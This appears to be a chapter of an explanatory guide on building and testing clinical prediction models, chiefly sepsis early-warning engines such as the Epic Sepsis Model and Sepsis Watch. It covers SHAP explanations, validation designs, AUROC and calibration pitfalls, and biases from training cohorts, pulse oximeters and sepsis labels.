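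| Available data | Model to start with | When to consider another |
|---|---|---|
| A few hundred events and a few dozen columns | Logistic regression | Trees give clearly better results on patients held back from training |
| Thousands of events, with vital signs and blood tests | Gradient-boosted trees | Important information lies in long sequences or notes |
| Millions of long histories and many diseases to predict | Generative or next-visit model | One disease matters most and has enough labelled cases for its own model |
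| Continuous watch data | Trees with hand-designed features | A pretrained model suits the device and its typical gaps |
| Detailed notes | Language model trained on known outcomes | Trees with a few items taken from the notes do as well |

Boosted trees suit Mrs Lind's ward because they can use her vital signs, trends, baselines and missing values, and can produce a new probability within moments of each reading. A language model could add a column that records whether any note since morning mentions pain, low urine output or a nurse's worry. Developers can train the trees with and without that column to see whether it helps.

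A generative model makes more sense for a health system that wants to predict hundreds of diseases over several years, because building and maintaining a separate model for each would be expensive. It is still worth checking whether a single blood test predicts a given disease better, as one did for diabetes when compared with Delphi-2M.

### What explanations of a prediction show

Staff who receive an alert will want to know what caused it. For logistic regression, the contributions in Mrs Lind's table show this. For trees and networks, developers often use SHAP values (Shapley additive explanations), which divide a prediction among its inputs. The method measures how much the prediction changes when each input is added, and averages that change over the different possible orders of adding them.

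Suppose an engine uses only two inputs.

| Inputs available | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3% |
| Fast pulse | 5% |
| Lactate order | 9% |
| Both | 15% |

The pulse adds 2 percentage points if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, for an average of 4. The lactate order adds 6 points if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, for an average of 8. The two averages add up to 12 points, the difference between 3% and 15%.

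The values describe how the engine arrived at 15%, not whether 15% is correct or what would help the patient. Cancelling the lactate order would lower the predicted risk without making Mrs Lind safer. When two inputs usually change together, as pulse and temperature do in a fever, the credit each one gets also depends on how the method fills in an input it has removed.

For Delphi-2M, Shmatko and colleagues calculated SHAP values by replacing diagnoses with "no event" tokens. One person's earlier digestive diseases raised their predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. Those diseases might have contributed to the cancer or been early signs of an undiagnosed tumour, and the SHAP values would look the same in both cases. Some links between diagnoses and predictions also reflect which sources supplied a person's records, and the team warns against treating any of the links as causal.

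SHAP values are more useful for finding faults in the engine. If a lactate order is the strongest input in most alerts, the engine probably depends on suspicions that staff already have. A value that points in a medically wrong direction can reveal a badly framed task, as with the fixed-time sepsis model that associated high oxygen saturation with sepsis.

Language models explain their predictions in sentences, which are easier to read but harder to trust. Turtel and colleagues had another language model compare written reasoning from before and after training, and it preferred the trained model's in 84% of 50 cases. But the training reward depended only on the final probability, and the comparison judged how good the reasoning looked, so neither shows that the stated reasons produced that probability. Developers can test this by editing a fact that the explanation cites, such as the lactate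 result, and checking whether the probability changes.

The facts in a model's explanation may also be wrong. In an automated test, 5.7% of ICUGuardian's answers to clinical questions contained invented facts or unsupported diagnoses. An explanation should therefore link each statement to the record entry that supports it.

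## Testing the model on new patients

Developers choose between boosted trees and a larger network by comparing their predictions for patients left out of both models' training data. They usually test first on patients much like those in the training data and last on patients at another hospital.

| Test | Patients | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split by patient | A random share of patients from the same hospital and years | Chance patterns that the model has learned | Changes over time, dependence on local habits |
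| Split by time | Patients admitted after the training period | Dependence on past patients and practice | Dependence on local habits |
| External validation | Patients from a place that supplied no training data | Dependence on one hospital's patients, habits and equipment | Performance at a third hospital |

None of the three tests can detect a fault that the test data share with the training data. For example, a model that predicts death in hospital from discharge codes, which are assigned after the stay ends, would do well at any hospital whose researchers also made the mistake of using them.

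### Keeping patients apart

Mrs Lind's rows of inputs for 16:00 and 17:00 are nearly identical. If a developer splits the rows at random, one may end up in the training data and the other in the test data, and the model can then score well just by matching the two. To prevent this, *Leveraging Clinical Time-Series Data for Prediction* (Sherman, Gurm and colleagues, 2018) kept all rows from one admission on the same side of the split. Splitting by patient is safer still, because some patients are admitted more than once.

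Testing a model on its own training patients can be very misleading. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed this with 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes and fitted a logistic regression to each sample. The model had four useful inputs and ten that were noise. It had an AUROC of 0.815 when fitted to all the patients, but models fitted to small samples had AUROCs from 0.7 to almost 1 on their own training patients.

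Holding back 30% of the patients removes that bias, but it works badly when data are scarce. A sample of 200 leaves 140 patients for training and 60 for testing, about nine of whom would have died, so both the model and its score are unreliable. A developer who dislikes the result can also split the data again until a better one turns up. Collins and colleagues prefer bootstrapping, which uses every patient for both purposes. With invented numbers, it works like this:

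1. Fit the model to all patients and measure its AUROC on the same patients, say 0.85.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size by picking patients at random, returning each one to the pool before the next draw. Some patients appear twice and others not at all.
3. Fit a new model to that sample. Measure it on the sample (0.87) and on the original patients (0.82). The difference, 0.05, is the optimism.
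4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times and subtract the average optimism from the first result. If the average is also 0.05, the corrected AUROC is 0.80.

Cross-validation is an alternative that takes less computation. The developer divides the patients into five or ten groups, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this until each group has been left out once. Few teams have the resources to train a large network even ten times. In that case, Collins and colleagues accept a single split into training and test sets if both are very large.

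### Later patients and other hospitals

Researchers disagree about splitting patient data into training and test sets by time. *Deep learning to predict emergency department revisit using static and dynamic features* used a time split instead of cross-validation because later patients give a more realistic test. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* calls a time split a weak form of validation. Collins and colleagues advise against it while a model is still in development. Training on the older years ignores current practice, but training on the newest years leaves only older data for testing.

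The case for a time split seems stronger for a ward engine, since the hospital will only use the engine on later patients. The developer can record the result of the time split and then refit the model to all the years, which answers much of the objection to splitting by time. If the AUROC falls from one year to the next within the old data, the hospital has an early sign that the engine will need frequent updates.

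Developers with data from several hospitals or regions can train a model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each. Collins and colleagues describe a model for deterioration in COVID-19 whose developers did this with data on 74,944 adults in nine parts of the UK. The AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.77. The developers still used all the data for the final model. The narrow range suggests that the model would perform similarly in another part of the UK, but it is weaker evidence about a hospital in another country.

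*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) defines external validation as applying a model, exactly as its developers specified it, to data not used to build it. Those data should come from the kind of patients and setting in which staff will use the engine. Collins and colleagues object to calling any model "validated", even after a good result, because performance varies between places and years.

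### Choosing the moments to test

A developer can test a model on the right patients but at the wrong points in their histories. The fixed-time sepsis model described earlier had this flaw, and Sherman and colleagues measured how much it can distort a result. They used intensive-care records from Boston to predict whether a patient's potassium would be too low 12 hours later.

Sherman and colleagues trained one model on moments exactly 12 hours before each potassium test. On similar moments in new patients, it had an AUROC of 0.897. When they applied it every 12 hours from admission, as a ward would, the AUROC was only 0.740. A model trained on moments at these regular intervals reached 0.829. The 0.740 and 0.829 may both be slightly too high, because when a patient had no new potassium result, the researchers reused the last one as the label, and the model may already have had that value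 as an input.

Patients with long stays also supply far more rows than others. Sherman and colleagues built a model that made daily predictions of death in hospital. They drew six moments at random from each training admission so that every admission counted equally, which raised the AUROC from 0.882 to 0.900.

Albu and colleagues add that developers should remove moments after the event. For example, a high score for Mrs Lind at 22:00 does not predict sepsis, because she is already being treated for it.

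### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. When the two match, the point lies on the diagonal. In the earlier table of 1,000 patients, the low and medium groups lie on the diagonal. The high group (predicted 60%, observed 40%) lies below it because the engine's predicted risk is too high for that group. A point above the diagonal means the predicted risk is too low.

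Two numbers help to summarise the plot. The observed/expected ratio divides the events that happened by the events that the engine predicted. In the example, 40 patients deteriorated and the engine predicted 50, so the ratio is 0.8. The other number is the calibration slope, b, in this equation:

log-odds of the event = a + b × predicted log-odds

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, the usual sign of overfitting. Here the slope is also about 0.8.

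Developers need both numbers, as two examples from Riley and colleagues show.

| | Death within 30 days of a heart attack | Breast cancer returning within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test | 38,642 | 686 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Observed/expected ratio | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| Calibration slope | 0.72 | 1.10 |
| Shape of the curve | On the diagonal up to 15%, below it from 20% | Mostly above the diagonal |

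The heart-attack model predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths, but its estimates for the patients it rated as high-risk were much too high. The cancer model had a calibration slope close to 1 but underestimated most patients' risk.

Many papers plot only ten points, one for each tenth of the patients. In the heart-attack example, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20% and the tenth averaged about 40%, so a ten-point plot would hide the worst errors. Riley and colleagues ask for a smooth curve through the individual patients, with a confidence band and a histogram of the predictions underneath. They also point out that an error matters only if it could change a decision. If doctors act at a risk of 5% to 10%, the heart-attack model could still be useful to them.

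Some engines produce scores rather than probabilities. The second version of Epic's sepsis model gives a score from 0 to 100, and Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. When they treated the scores as probabilities, the average calibration error was 0.05, or about five percentage points, which is large for a group where only 2.9% had sepsis. A hospital that wants to show staff a probability would have to recalibrate the scores on its own patients.

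### One score per stay, or every score

An engine that updates every 15 minutes gives each patient dozens or hundreds of scores, and researchers test these in two ways. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* defines both for PICTURE, a model that predicts deterioration. In encounter-level testing, each hospital stay counts once. Its score is the highest between admission and a cut-off at least 30 minutes before the first event, or the highest of the whole stay if there was no event. In prediction-level testing, each score counts separately and is a positive case if the event follows within a set period, which is 24 hours for PICTURE.

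The two methods can give very different results for the same scores. Here are an engine's scores for five invented patients, taken every four hours. Bold marks scores from the eight hours before sepsis began.

| Patient | Hour 0 | Hour 4 | Hour 8 | Hour 12 | Hour 16 | Hour 20 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 22 | 24 | 38 | **18** | **44** | Sepsis at hour 24 |
| B | 8 | **14** | **36** | | | | Sepsis at hour 12 |
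| C | 6 | 10 | | | | | Home at hour 8 |
| D | 16 | 20 | | | | | Home at hour 8 |
| E | 23 | 28 | 32 | 27 | 21 | 15 | Home at hour 24 |

At the encounter level, the patients with sepsis have highest scores of 44 and 36, and the others have 10, 20 and 32. In all six pairs, the patient with sepsis has the higher score, so the AUROC is 1.

At the prediction level, the four bold scores and 15 others form 60 pairs. The bold score of 44 is higher than all 15 of the others, 36 is higher than 14 of them, 18 is higher than six of them, and 14 is higher than four of them. The bold score is higher in 39 of the 60 pairs, so the AUROC is 39 / 60 = 0.65.

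Encounter-level testing leaves out the engine's low scores of 14 and 18, given only eight hours before sepsis. It also leaves out patient A's score of 38 from 12 hours before sepsis, a score that would be a false alarm in a test with an eight-hour horizon.

The number of scores per patient also affects the AUROC when researchers use each patient's highest score. If an engine produces random numbers, and a patient with sepsis has m scores and a patient without it has n, each of the m + n scores is equally likely to be the highest. The patient with sepsis therefore has the highest score with probability m / (m + n). At one score every 15 minutes, a patient with sepsis has 32 scores from the eight hours before it began, while a patient who goes home from the emergency department after four hours has 16. Comparing such patients would give the random engine an AUROC of 32 / 48 = 0.67.

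The bias can also lower the AUROC. If the patients without sepsis stayed 30 hours and collected 120 scores each, the same engine would have an AUROC of only 0.21. Encounter-level testing therefore inflates the AUROC most when many of the patients without the event go home quickly. Real scores change slowly from one quarter of an hour to the next, so the bias in either direction is smaller than with random numbers.

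*Signatures of illness in children requiring unplanned intubation* describes encounter-level testing as a way to get an artificially high AUROC. It argues that a peak score long before the diagnosis, or after it, does not help a clinician at the bedside. This criticism is fair for an engine that sends alerts, but it seems too harsh when the hospital uses the score to decide once per stay who goes on a watch list.

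The result of prediction-level testing depends on the chosen horizon, and patients with long stays dominate it. *Development of an enhanced scoring system to predict ICU readmission* notes that the usual calculation wrongly treats repeated scores from one patient as independent. This makes the result look more certain than it is. When calculating confidence intervals, Dutta and colleagues avoided this error by resampling whole encounters and allowing for repeat visits by the same patient.

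### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model, a logistic regression, in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In the 2021 test mentioned earlier, University of Michigan researchers used nearly 40,000 hospital stays and found an encounter-level AUROC of 0.63, well below Epic's own figures. They used a different label from Epic's and removed scores that came after a clinician had already intervened. At the alert threshold they examined, the model identified a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition.

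Later tests of the first version gave AUROCs ranging from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest came from the test by Kamran and colleagues on scores from before treatment, and the highest came from a study that used diagnosis codes as the label. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses.

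The second version, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees and allows local tuning. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in February 2026, tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using Sepsis-3 as the label. The researchers set a separate threshold for each one so that the engine flagged 60% of sepsis cases before onset.

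| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| **One score per encounter** | | | | |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before onset | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| AUROC before clinicians' first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
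| **Every score, sepsis within 4 hours** | | | | |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity | 25% | 42% | 44% | 37% |
| Positive predictive value | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The first version had encounter-level AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 at the four systems. The second did better at all four, but the differences between hospitals remained large. The engine did best where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, because those patients usually arrive with an infection. Sepsis that develops in hospital, like Mrs Lind's, is more complicated and harder to predict.

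The median lead times cover only patients the engine flagged correctly, and individual times vary widely. In Oregon, a quarter of these patients first crossed the threshold more than 81 hours before onset. A warning that early counts as a success at the encounter level but as a false alarm with a four-hour horizon, which helps explain why the positive predictive value falls from 26% to 2%.

The engine also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count yet. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. Counting them as missed would lower the engine's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. An alert might not have helped many of them, though, because they met the label's criteria within an hour of arriving.

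### Was the second version ahead of the clinicians?

The "first order" row in the table uses only scores from before staff first ordered an antibiotic, a lactate test or a culture. The AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03, and the median lead time before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The first version's performance fell more in the same comparison.

Two features of the study may have made the engine look more accurate than it is. Staff could see its alerts, and an alert can prompt the cultures and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 requires, so the engine may have helped make some of its own predictions correct. The share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably when the hospitals switched versions, which is some evidence against this, but the first version had already been sending alerts. The label also leaves out patients with sepsis whom staff never treated for it, so the study can't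 show whether the engine finds the cases that clinicians miss altogether.

Dutta and colleagues avoided the first problem by running their copy in silent mode at Mass General Brigham. For Sepsis-3, removing scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC. This result is less impressive because they dated the onset of Sepsis-3 from the culture or antibiotic. When they kept only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. That is still clearly better than chance, but the drop is much larger than any in the four-system study.

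In both studies, every hospital had tuned or trained the engine on its own earlier patients, so neither is strictly an external validation. The results are closer to those of a split by time. They are relevant to a hospital that plans to do the same, but they don't show how the engine performs without local tuning or training.

### Why Tufts found 0.62

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the untuned, "global" version of the second model on 31,951 stays, 1,049 of which involved sepsis. The engine ran in silent mode at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area.

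For the encounter-level test, they took each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or over the whole stay if the patient never had it. The AUROC was 0.86. For the prediction-level test, they started two hours after admission. Every hour, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay and averaged these, giving more weight to hours with more patients. The weighted average was 0.62.

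| | Four health systems | Mass General Brigham | Tufts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Tuned at each system | Trained on its own records | Global |
| Encounter-level AUROC | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Prediction-level AUROC | 0.75–0.86 (4 hours), 0.75–0.85 (12 hours) | 0.84 (8 hours) | 0.62 (8 hours) |
| Prediction-level method | One AUROC for all scores | One AUROC for all scores | Average of hourly AUROCs |

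The prediction horizon can't explain much of the gap, because the AUROC barely changed between 4 and 12 hours in the four-system study, and Tufts used 8 hours. The lack of local tuning probably matters more, and Tuttle and colleagues expect tuning to improve their results. Yet the untuned engine's encounter-level AUROC was well within the range of the tuned engines.

The hourly averaging probably explains a large part of this. Suppose an engine's only information about a patient is the time since admission.

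| Hour of stay | Patients | Sepsis within 8 hours | Score given to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 2 | 2 |

All the scores within each hour are tied, so both hourly AUROCs and their average are 0.5. When all 2,000 scores are pooled, the AUROC is 0.72, because most of the sepsis follows the higher scores at hour 2. The engine has learned that sepsis is more common early on, but its scores don't help a nurse decide which of two patients to see first at the same hour.

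The Tufts data had this pattern. Of the sepsis cases, 72% began within 12 hours of admission, and 13.6% of scores in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. That difference raises a single AUROC calculated for all scores, but not one calculated for each hour. The weighting may have lowered the average further, because each hour was weighted by its number of patients, so hours with many patients and hardly any sepsis counted heavily. Calculating one AUROC for all the Tufts scores would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

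The studies agree much more closely on positive predictive value than on AUROC. At the prediction level, it was about 4% at Tufts and 2% to 5% in the four-system study at horizons of 4 and 12 hours. A nurse who responded to every alert would find a similar share of false alarms in both studies, even though one AUROC looks mediocre and the others look good.

### What happens when alerts are muted

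Hospitals often silence further alerts on a patient for some hours after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues added an eight-hour silence to their prediction-level test, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, suppress alerts that would have come closer to onset.

With a threshold of 25, the engine alerts at hour 12 for Patient A in the invented example. If that alert mutes the next two scores, staff never see the alert at hour 20, four hours before sepsis. The test counts one false alarm and one missed event. But a nurse might have examined the patient at hour 12 and found the infection. An AUROC of 0.53 therefore means that the alerts left after muting are poorly timed for an eight-hour horizon, though staff may still have received useful warnings.

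The right test depends on what staff will do with the score.

| Use of the score | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Put a patient on a watch list once per stay | Encounter level, with the same time window for patients with and without sepsis |
| Call a nurse to the bedside now | Prediction level, with a horizon that matches the response |
| Decide which of tonight's patients to see first | AUROC among patients at the same point in their stay |
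| Send alerts with a silent period | Replay of the alerts that staff would see, with their timing |

The test should also use patients from the place where the alerts will appear. At Mass General Brigham, the eight-hour AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The relevant figure for an engine on Mrs Lind's ward is 0.82.

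## Checking whom the training data represent

An engine can predict accurately for a ward as a whole but poorly for one group of patients. Mrs Lind, for example, is 71 and recovering from surgery. If the training data included few older women or few surgical patients, her predicted risk is based mostly on what happened to patients unlike her. Developers can check for such gaps in the data in five steps.

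1. Compare the training patients with the people the engine will serve, by age, sex, ethnicity, illnesses, care setting and measuring device.
2. Count the events in each group, because a group with many patients can still have few events.
3. Measure sensitivity, false alarms, AUROC and calibration in each group, with margins of error.
4. Look for the cause of any gap. The group may be missing from the data, its volunteers may be unusually healthy, or its records, sensors or labels may differ from everyone else's.
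5. Decide whether to collect more data, retune the engine or keep it away from that group.

### A kidney model trained mostly on men

In 2019 Google's DeepMind and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) presented a neural network that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They trained it on the records of VA patients, only 6.38% of whom were women. Fierce Biotech's *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* notes that the developers acknowledged in their original paper that this could be a problem.

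Cao (2024), in *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, tested how much this mattered. The VA's computing platform lacked the processors for a large neural network, so Cao's team rebuilt the boosted-tree version that DeepMind had also tried. They trained it on VA patients and tested it at both the VA and the University of Michigan. The two groups of patients differed in much more than sex.

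| | VA | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 278,813 | 165,359 |
| Women | 6% | 50% |
| Average age | 69 | 57 |
| Black patients | 20% | 11% |
| Heart failure before admission | 14% | 26% |
| Liver disease before admission | 9% | 20% |
| Kidney injury during the stay | 10% | 16% |
| Women's stays with severe kidney injury | 94 | 1,198 |

The last row shows why developers should count events. The VA data included almost 16,000 stays by women, but severe kidney injury developed in only 94 of them. "Severe" here means that creatinine more than tripled or reached 4.0 mg/dL, or that the patient needed dialysis.

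For kidney injury of any severity, the model ranked women's risk nearly as well as men's at the VA (AUROC 0.794 against 0.819) and about equally well at Michigan. For severe injury, it did clearly worse for women at both sites. Cao then continued the training on Michigan patients, half of them women, adding 10 trees to the model's original 160.

| AUROC for severe kidney injury | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
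| VA, original model | 0.711 | 0.839 |
| VA, updated model | 0.691 | 0.828 |
| Michigan, original model | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| Michigan, updated model | 0.855 | 0.886 |

The VA figures for women are unreliable. Only a fifth of the VA stays were in the test set, so the figures are probably based on about 19 stays with severe injury. The model made a prediction every six hours, which turned those stays into 88 positive cases, and the published margin of error for the original model (0.652 to 0.770) was calculated as if all 88 were independent. The Michigan test had far more events, and the gap it found is unlikely to be due to chance.

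The update helped women at Michigan most, but men gained too, so much of the improvement probably came from learning about Michigan's patients and routines, not just from training on more women. The update also lowered the AUROC for predicting dialysis at Michigan from 0.956 to 0.935. It didn't solve the problem at the VA, where the gap between the sexes grew slightly, though that change is too small to interpret with so few women.

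Cao's team also reweighted the Michigan women to resemble the VA women in average age, share of white patients, and rates of chronic kidney disease and heart failure. The model still performed differently on the two groups. University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works* suggests that VA staff may treat men and women differently. This is plausible, but the two groups of women could still differ in many other aspects of health. Cao's results also come from the rebuilt model, which had an AUROC of 0.820 on VA patients, compared with 0.921 for DeepMind's network on its own test set.

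Training on one sex does not always harm predictions for the other. *An empirical study on KDIGO-defined acute kidney injury prediction* applied intensive-care models trained on one sex to the other and found no problem after correcting for the different rates of kidney injury. In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma*, a liver-cancer model trained on men had an AUROC of 0.927 in men but 0.834 in women. Part of that drop could arise because the cancer is harder to predict in women, so the fairer comparison is with a model trained and tested on women. Training on both sexes together gave the best results.

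### Volunteers and survivors

Delphi-2M, the model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases, learned from the data of UK Biobank volunteers. Shmatko and colleagues report that these volunteers are on average wealthier and better educated than the British population, and that a larger share of them are white. They are also healthier, so a model trained on their data may predict disease rates that are too low for everyone else.

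UK Biobank also underrepresents early deaths, because it recruited most participants between the ages of 40 and 70, and people who had already died could not join. Suppose that 100 people develop a cancer at age 50 and 40 of them die before age 60. A study that recruits at age 60 can enrol only the 60 survivors. A model trained on their records from birth onward learns a ten-year death risk of 0% instead of 40%. Developers can avoid this by counting deaths and years at risk only from the day each person joined.

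Survivor bias may also cause a model to learn false links. People must be alive to be recruited, so recorded mortality is zero until recruitment and then jumps, and the model may link that jump to whatever staff measured that day, such as body mass index. The data also include little follow-up past the age of 80, and Shmatko and colleagues consider Delphi-2M unreliable at those ages.

To test the model outside this cohort, they applied it unchanged to registry data on 1.93 million Danes. Denmark's registries cover the whole population, not just volunteers. The average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in the matching UK test, which left a year between the last available data and the diagnoses to predict. (The 0.76 given earlier is for the easier task of predicting the next diagnosis without this gap.) The Danish data lacked body mass index, smoking and alcohol use, which may explain part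 of the small drop.

This is good evidence that Delphi-2M's ranking of people carries over to another wealthy European country. It doesn't show that the predicted rates are right for Danes, because the AUROC measures only ranking. A health service that wants to use the rates for planning has to compare predicted and observed cases in its own population.

### When the record reveals where someone was treated

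UK Biobank combines participants' reports with records from general practices, hospitals, and cancer and death registries, but not every source is available for every person and period. Delphi-2M learned to use these gaps in its predictions. Hospitals supply 93% of the septicaemia diagnoses in the data, and the model predicts a septicaemia rate eight times as high for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, the predicted rate is ten times as high on average.

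Some of this difference is real, since people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. But the model would also give a low risk to someone whose hospital records never reached the database. Suppose two neighbours have the same illnesses and have both stayed in hospital, but only one has hospital data in the cohort. If the model gives the neighbour without those data a yearly septicaemia risk of 1 in 1,000, it might give the other about 8 in 1,000.

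Developers can measure this effect with people whose records are complete. They delete one source from a copy of each history, run the model on both versions and compare the predicted risks. If deleting the hospital entries for minor injuries makes the predicted risk of septicaemia fall sharply, the model is relying on where the record came from. The same test is useful for a model used on a hospital ward when some patients have years of local history and others arrive from a hospital with a different record system.

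### Sensors that work better on some people

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a finger and estimates oxygen saturation from how much of each the blood absorbs. Skin pigment absorbs light too, and oximeters can read too high in people with darker skin. A falsely high reading makes a patient who is short of oxygen look healthier than she is.

At 18:00 Mrs Lind's oximeter read 94%, which scored 1 point on NEWS2, and her total was 6. If the device was reading 3 percentage points too high, her true saturation was 91%, which scores 3 points. Her total would then have been 8, enough for an emergency assessment instead of an urgent review.

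A learned engine receives the same wrong reading. In principle it could learn that a reading of 94% is more worrying in some patients, but hospitals rarely record skin tone, and ethnicity is a poor substitute. Testing the engine separately on each group may also miss the error. If the label is based on oximeter readings, which some versions of the SOFA score use to judge whether the lungs are failing, the error affects both the prediction and the label it is checked against, so the two may agree even when both are wrong.

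The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has begun to clear devices designed to address this problem. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the sensor achieves an accuracy of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. Medtronic has also announced FDA clearance for an oximetry system with a new processor, which it says is meant to give more consistent readings across skin tones.

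The 1.6% is a root-mean-square error, which combines a constant bias with random scatter:

error² = bias² + scatter²

A device that reads 1.2 points too high in one group, with a scatter of 1.06 points, has an error of √(1.2² + 1.06²) = 1.6 points, the same as a device with no bias and a scatter of 1.6 points. A hospital buying sensors should therefore ask for the bias in each skin-tone group, including at low saturations, where errors matter most.

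Clearing a new oximeter doesn't correct the older devices' readings already in the training data. It may also create a mismatch, because an engine trained on the old errors will now receive different ones. If the history records which device took each reading, developers can compare oximeter readings with oxygen levels from arterial blood samples taken within a few minutes, for each device and group of patients. These comparisons are also biased, because staff take arterial samples mainly from very sick people.

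### Illness that nobody recorded

All the tests so far assume the labels are equally accurate for everyone. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 people with sepsis. Staff recognise and treat 90 in one group but only 60 in the other, where patients have more trouble getting care. Most sepsis labels count only treated patients, so the records show rates of 9% and 6%.

An engine trained on these labels will underestimate the second group's risk by 40%, but will appear perfectly calibrated when tested on the same labels. If it flags any of the 40 untreated patients, those alerts will count as false alarms, so retraining it to reduce false alarms could make it worse at finding such patients.

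The label in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* misses untreated patients in this way. The study's figures on patients at the four health systems give these rates of recorded sepsis:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| White patients | 4.5% | 6.8% | 4.9% | 2.3% |

The gap might be real, for example because White patients were older or came to the emergency department less often with minor problems. It might also arise partly because staff recognised or treated sepsis less often in Black patients. These explanations can't be distinguished from the records, or by comparing AUROCs, because every AUROC depends on the same label.

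Developers need evidence that depends less on the original staff's decisions. They can ask clinicians to review a random sample of records from each group, including those of patients without the label. They can also check whether staff took blood cultures equally often from patients with similar vital signs in each group, and whether patients recorded as free of sepsis died at similar rates across groups. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* used a cohort in which an expert unit had confirmed each case of sepsis in real time, instead of taking labels from discharge codes. Even such labels leave out people who never reached the hospital.

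### From one hospital to another

Hospitals differ in all these respects at once, so the same engine can perform quite differently at different hospitals. Researchers compared the first Epic sepsis model's performance at nine US hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. It did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. According to University of Michigan IHPI, the researchers' explanation is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in patients who are already very sick. They suggest that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Nine hospitals are too few to show which characteristic mattered most, because hospitals that treat more cancer tend to have more sepsis too.

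Sepsis Watch, Duke University's neural network, performed better when researchers tested it elsewhere. It was trained on records from a single hospital in North Carolina in 2014 and 2015. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, gives details for each site. The last column shows the sensitivity at a threshold where one alert in five is correct.

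| Emergency department | AUROC | AUPRC | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akron City, at a hospital | 0.919 | 0.252 | 76% |
| Barberton, at a hospital | 0.906 | 0.248 | 71% |
| Wadsworth, standalone | 0.928 | 0.216 | 61% |
| Green, standalone | 0.960 | 0.177 | 27% |

The AUROCs are similar to those at Duke, which were 0.882 on held-back patients and 0.943 on later ones. But Green, the site with the highest AUROC, had by far the lowest sensitivity, probably because sepsis is rarer there and the threshold has to be very strict to keep one alert in five correct. A manager who looked only at the AUROCs would have expected Green to benefit most.

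Sepsis Watch also performed similarly in Black and white patients. The researchers credit its training data, in which 30% of patients were Black. They may be right, but they did not compare it with a model trained on less diverse patients. The similar performance may also be partly due to the label, which is based on temperature, pulse, blood pressure and blood tests that the engine also uses as inputs. The test covered only the first 36 hours after arrival, and Duke staff who developed or run Sepsis Watch took part in it.

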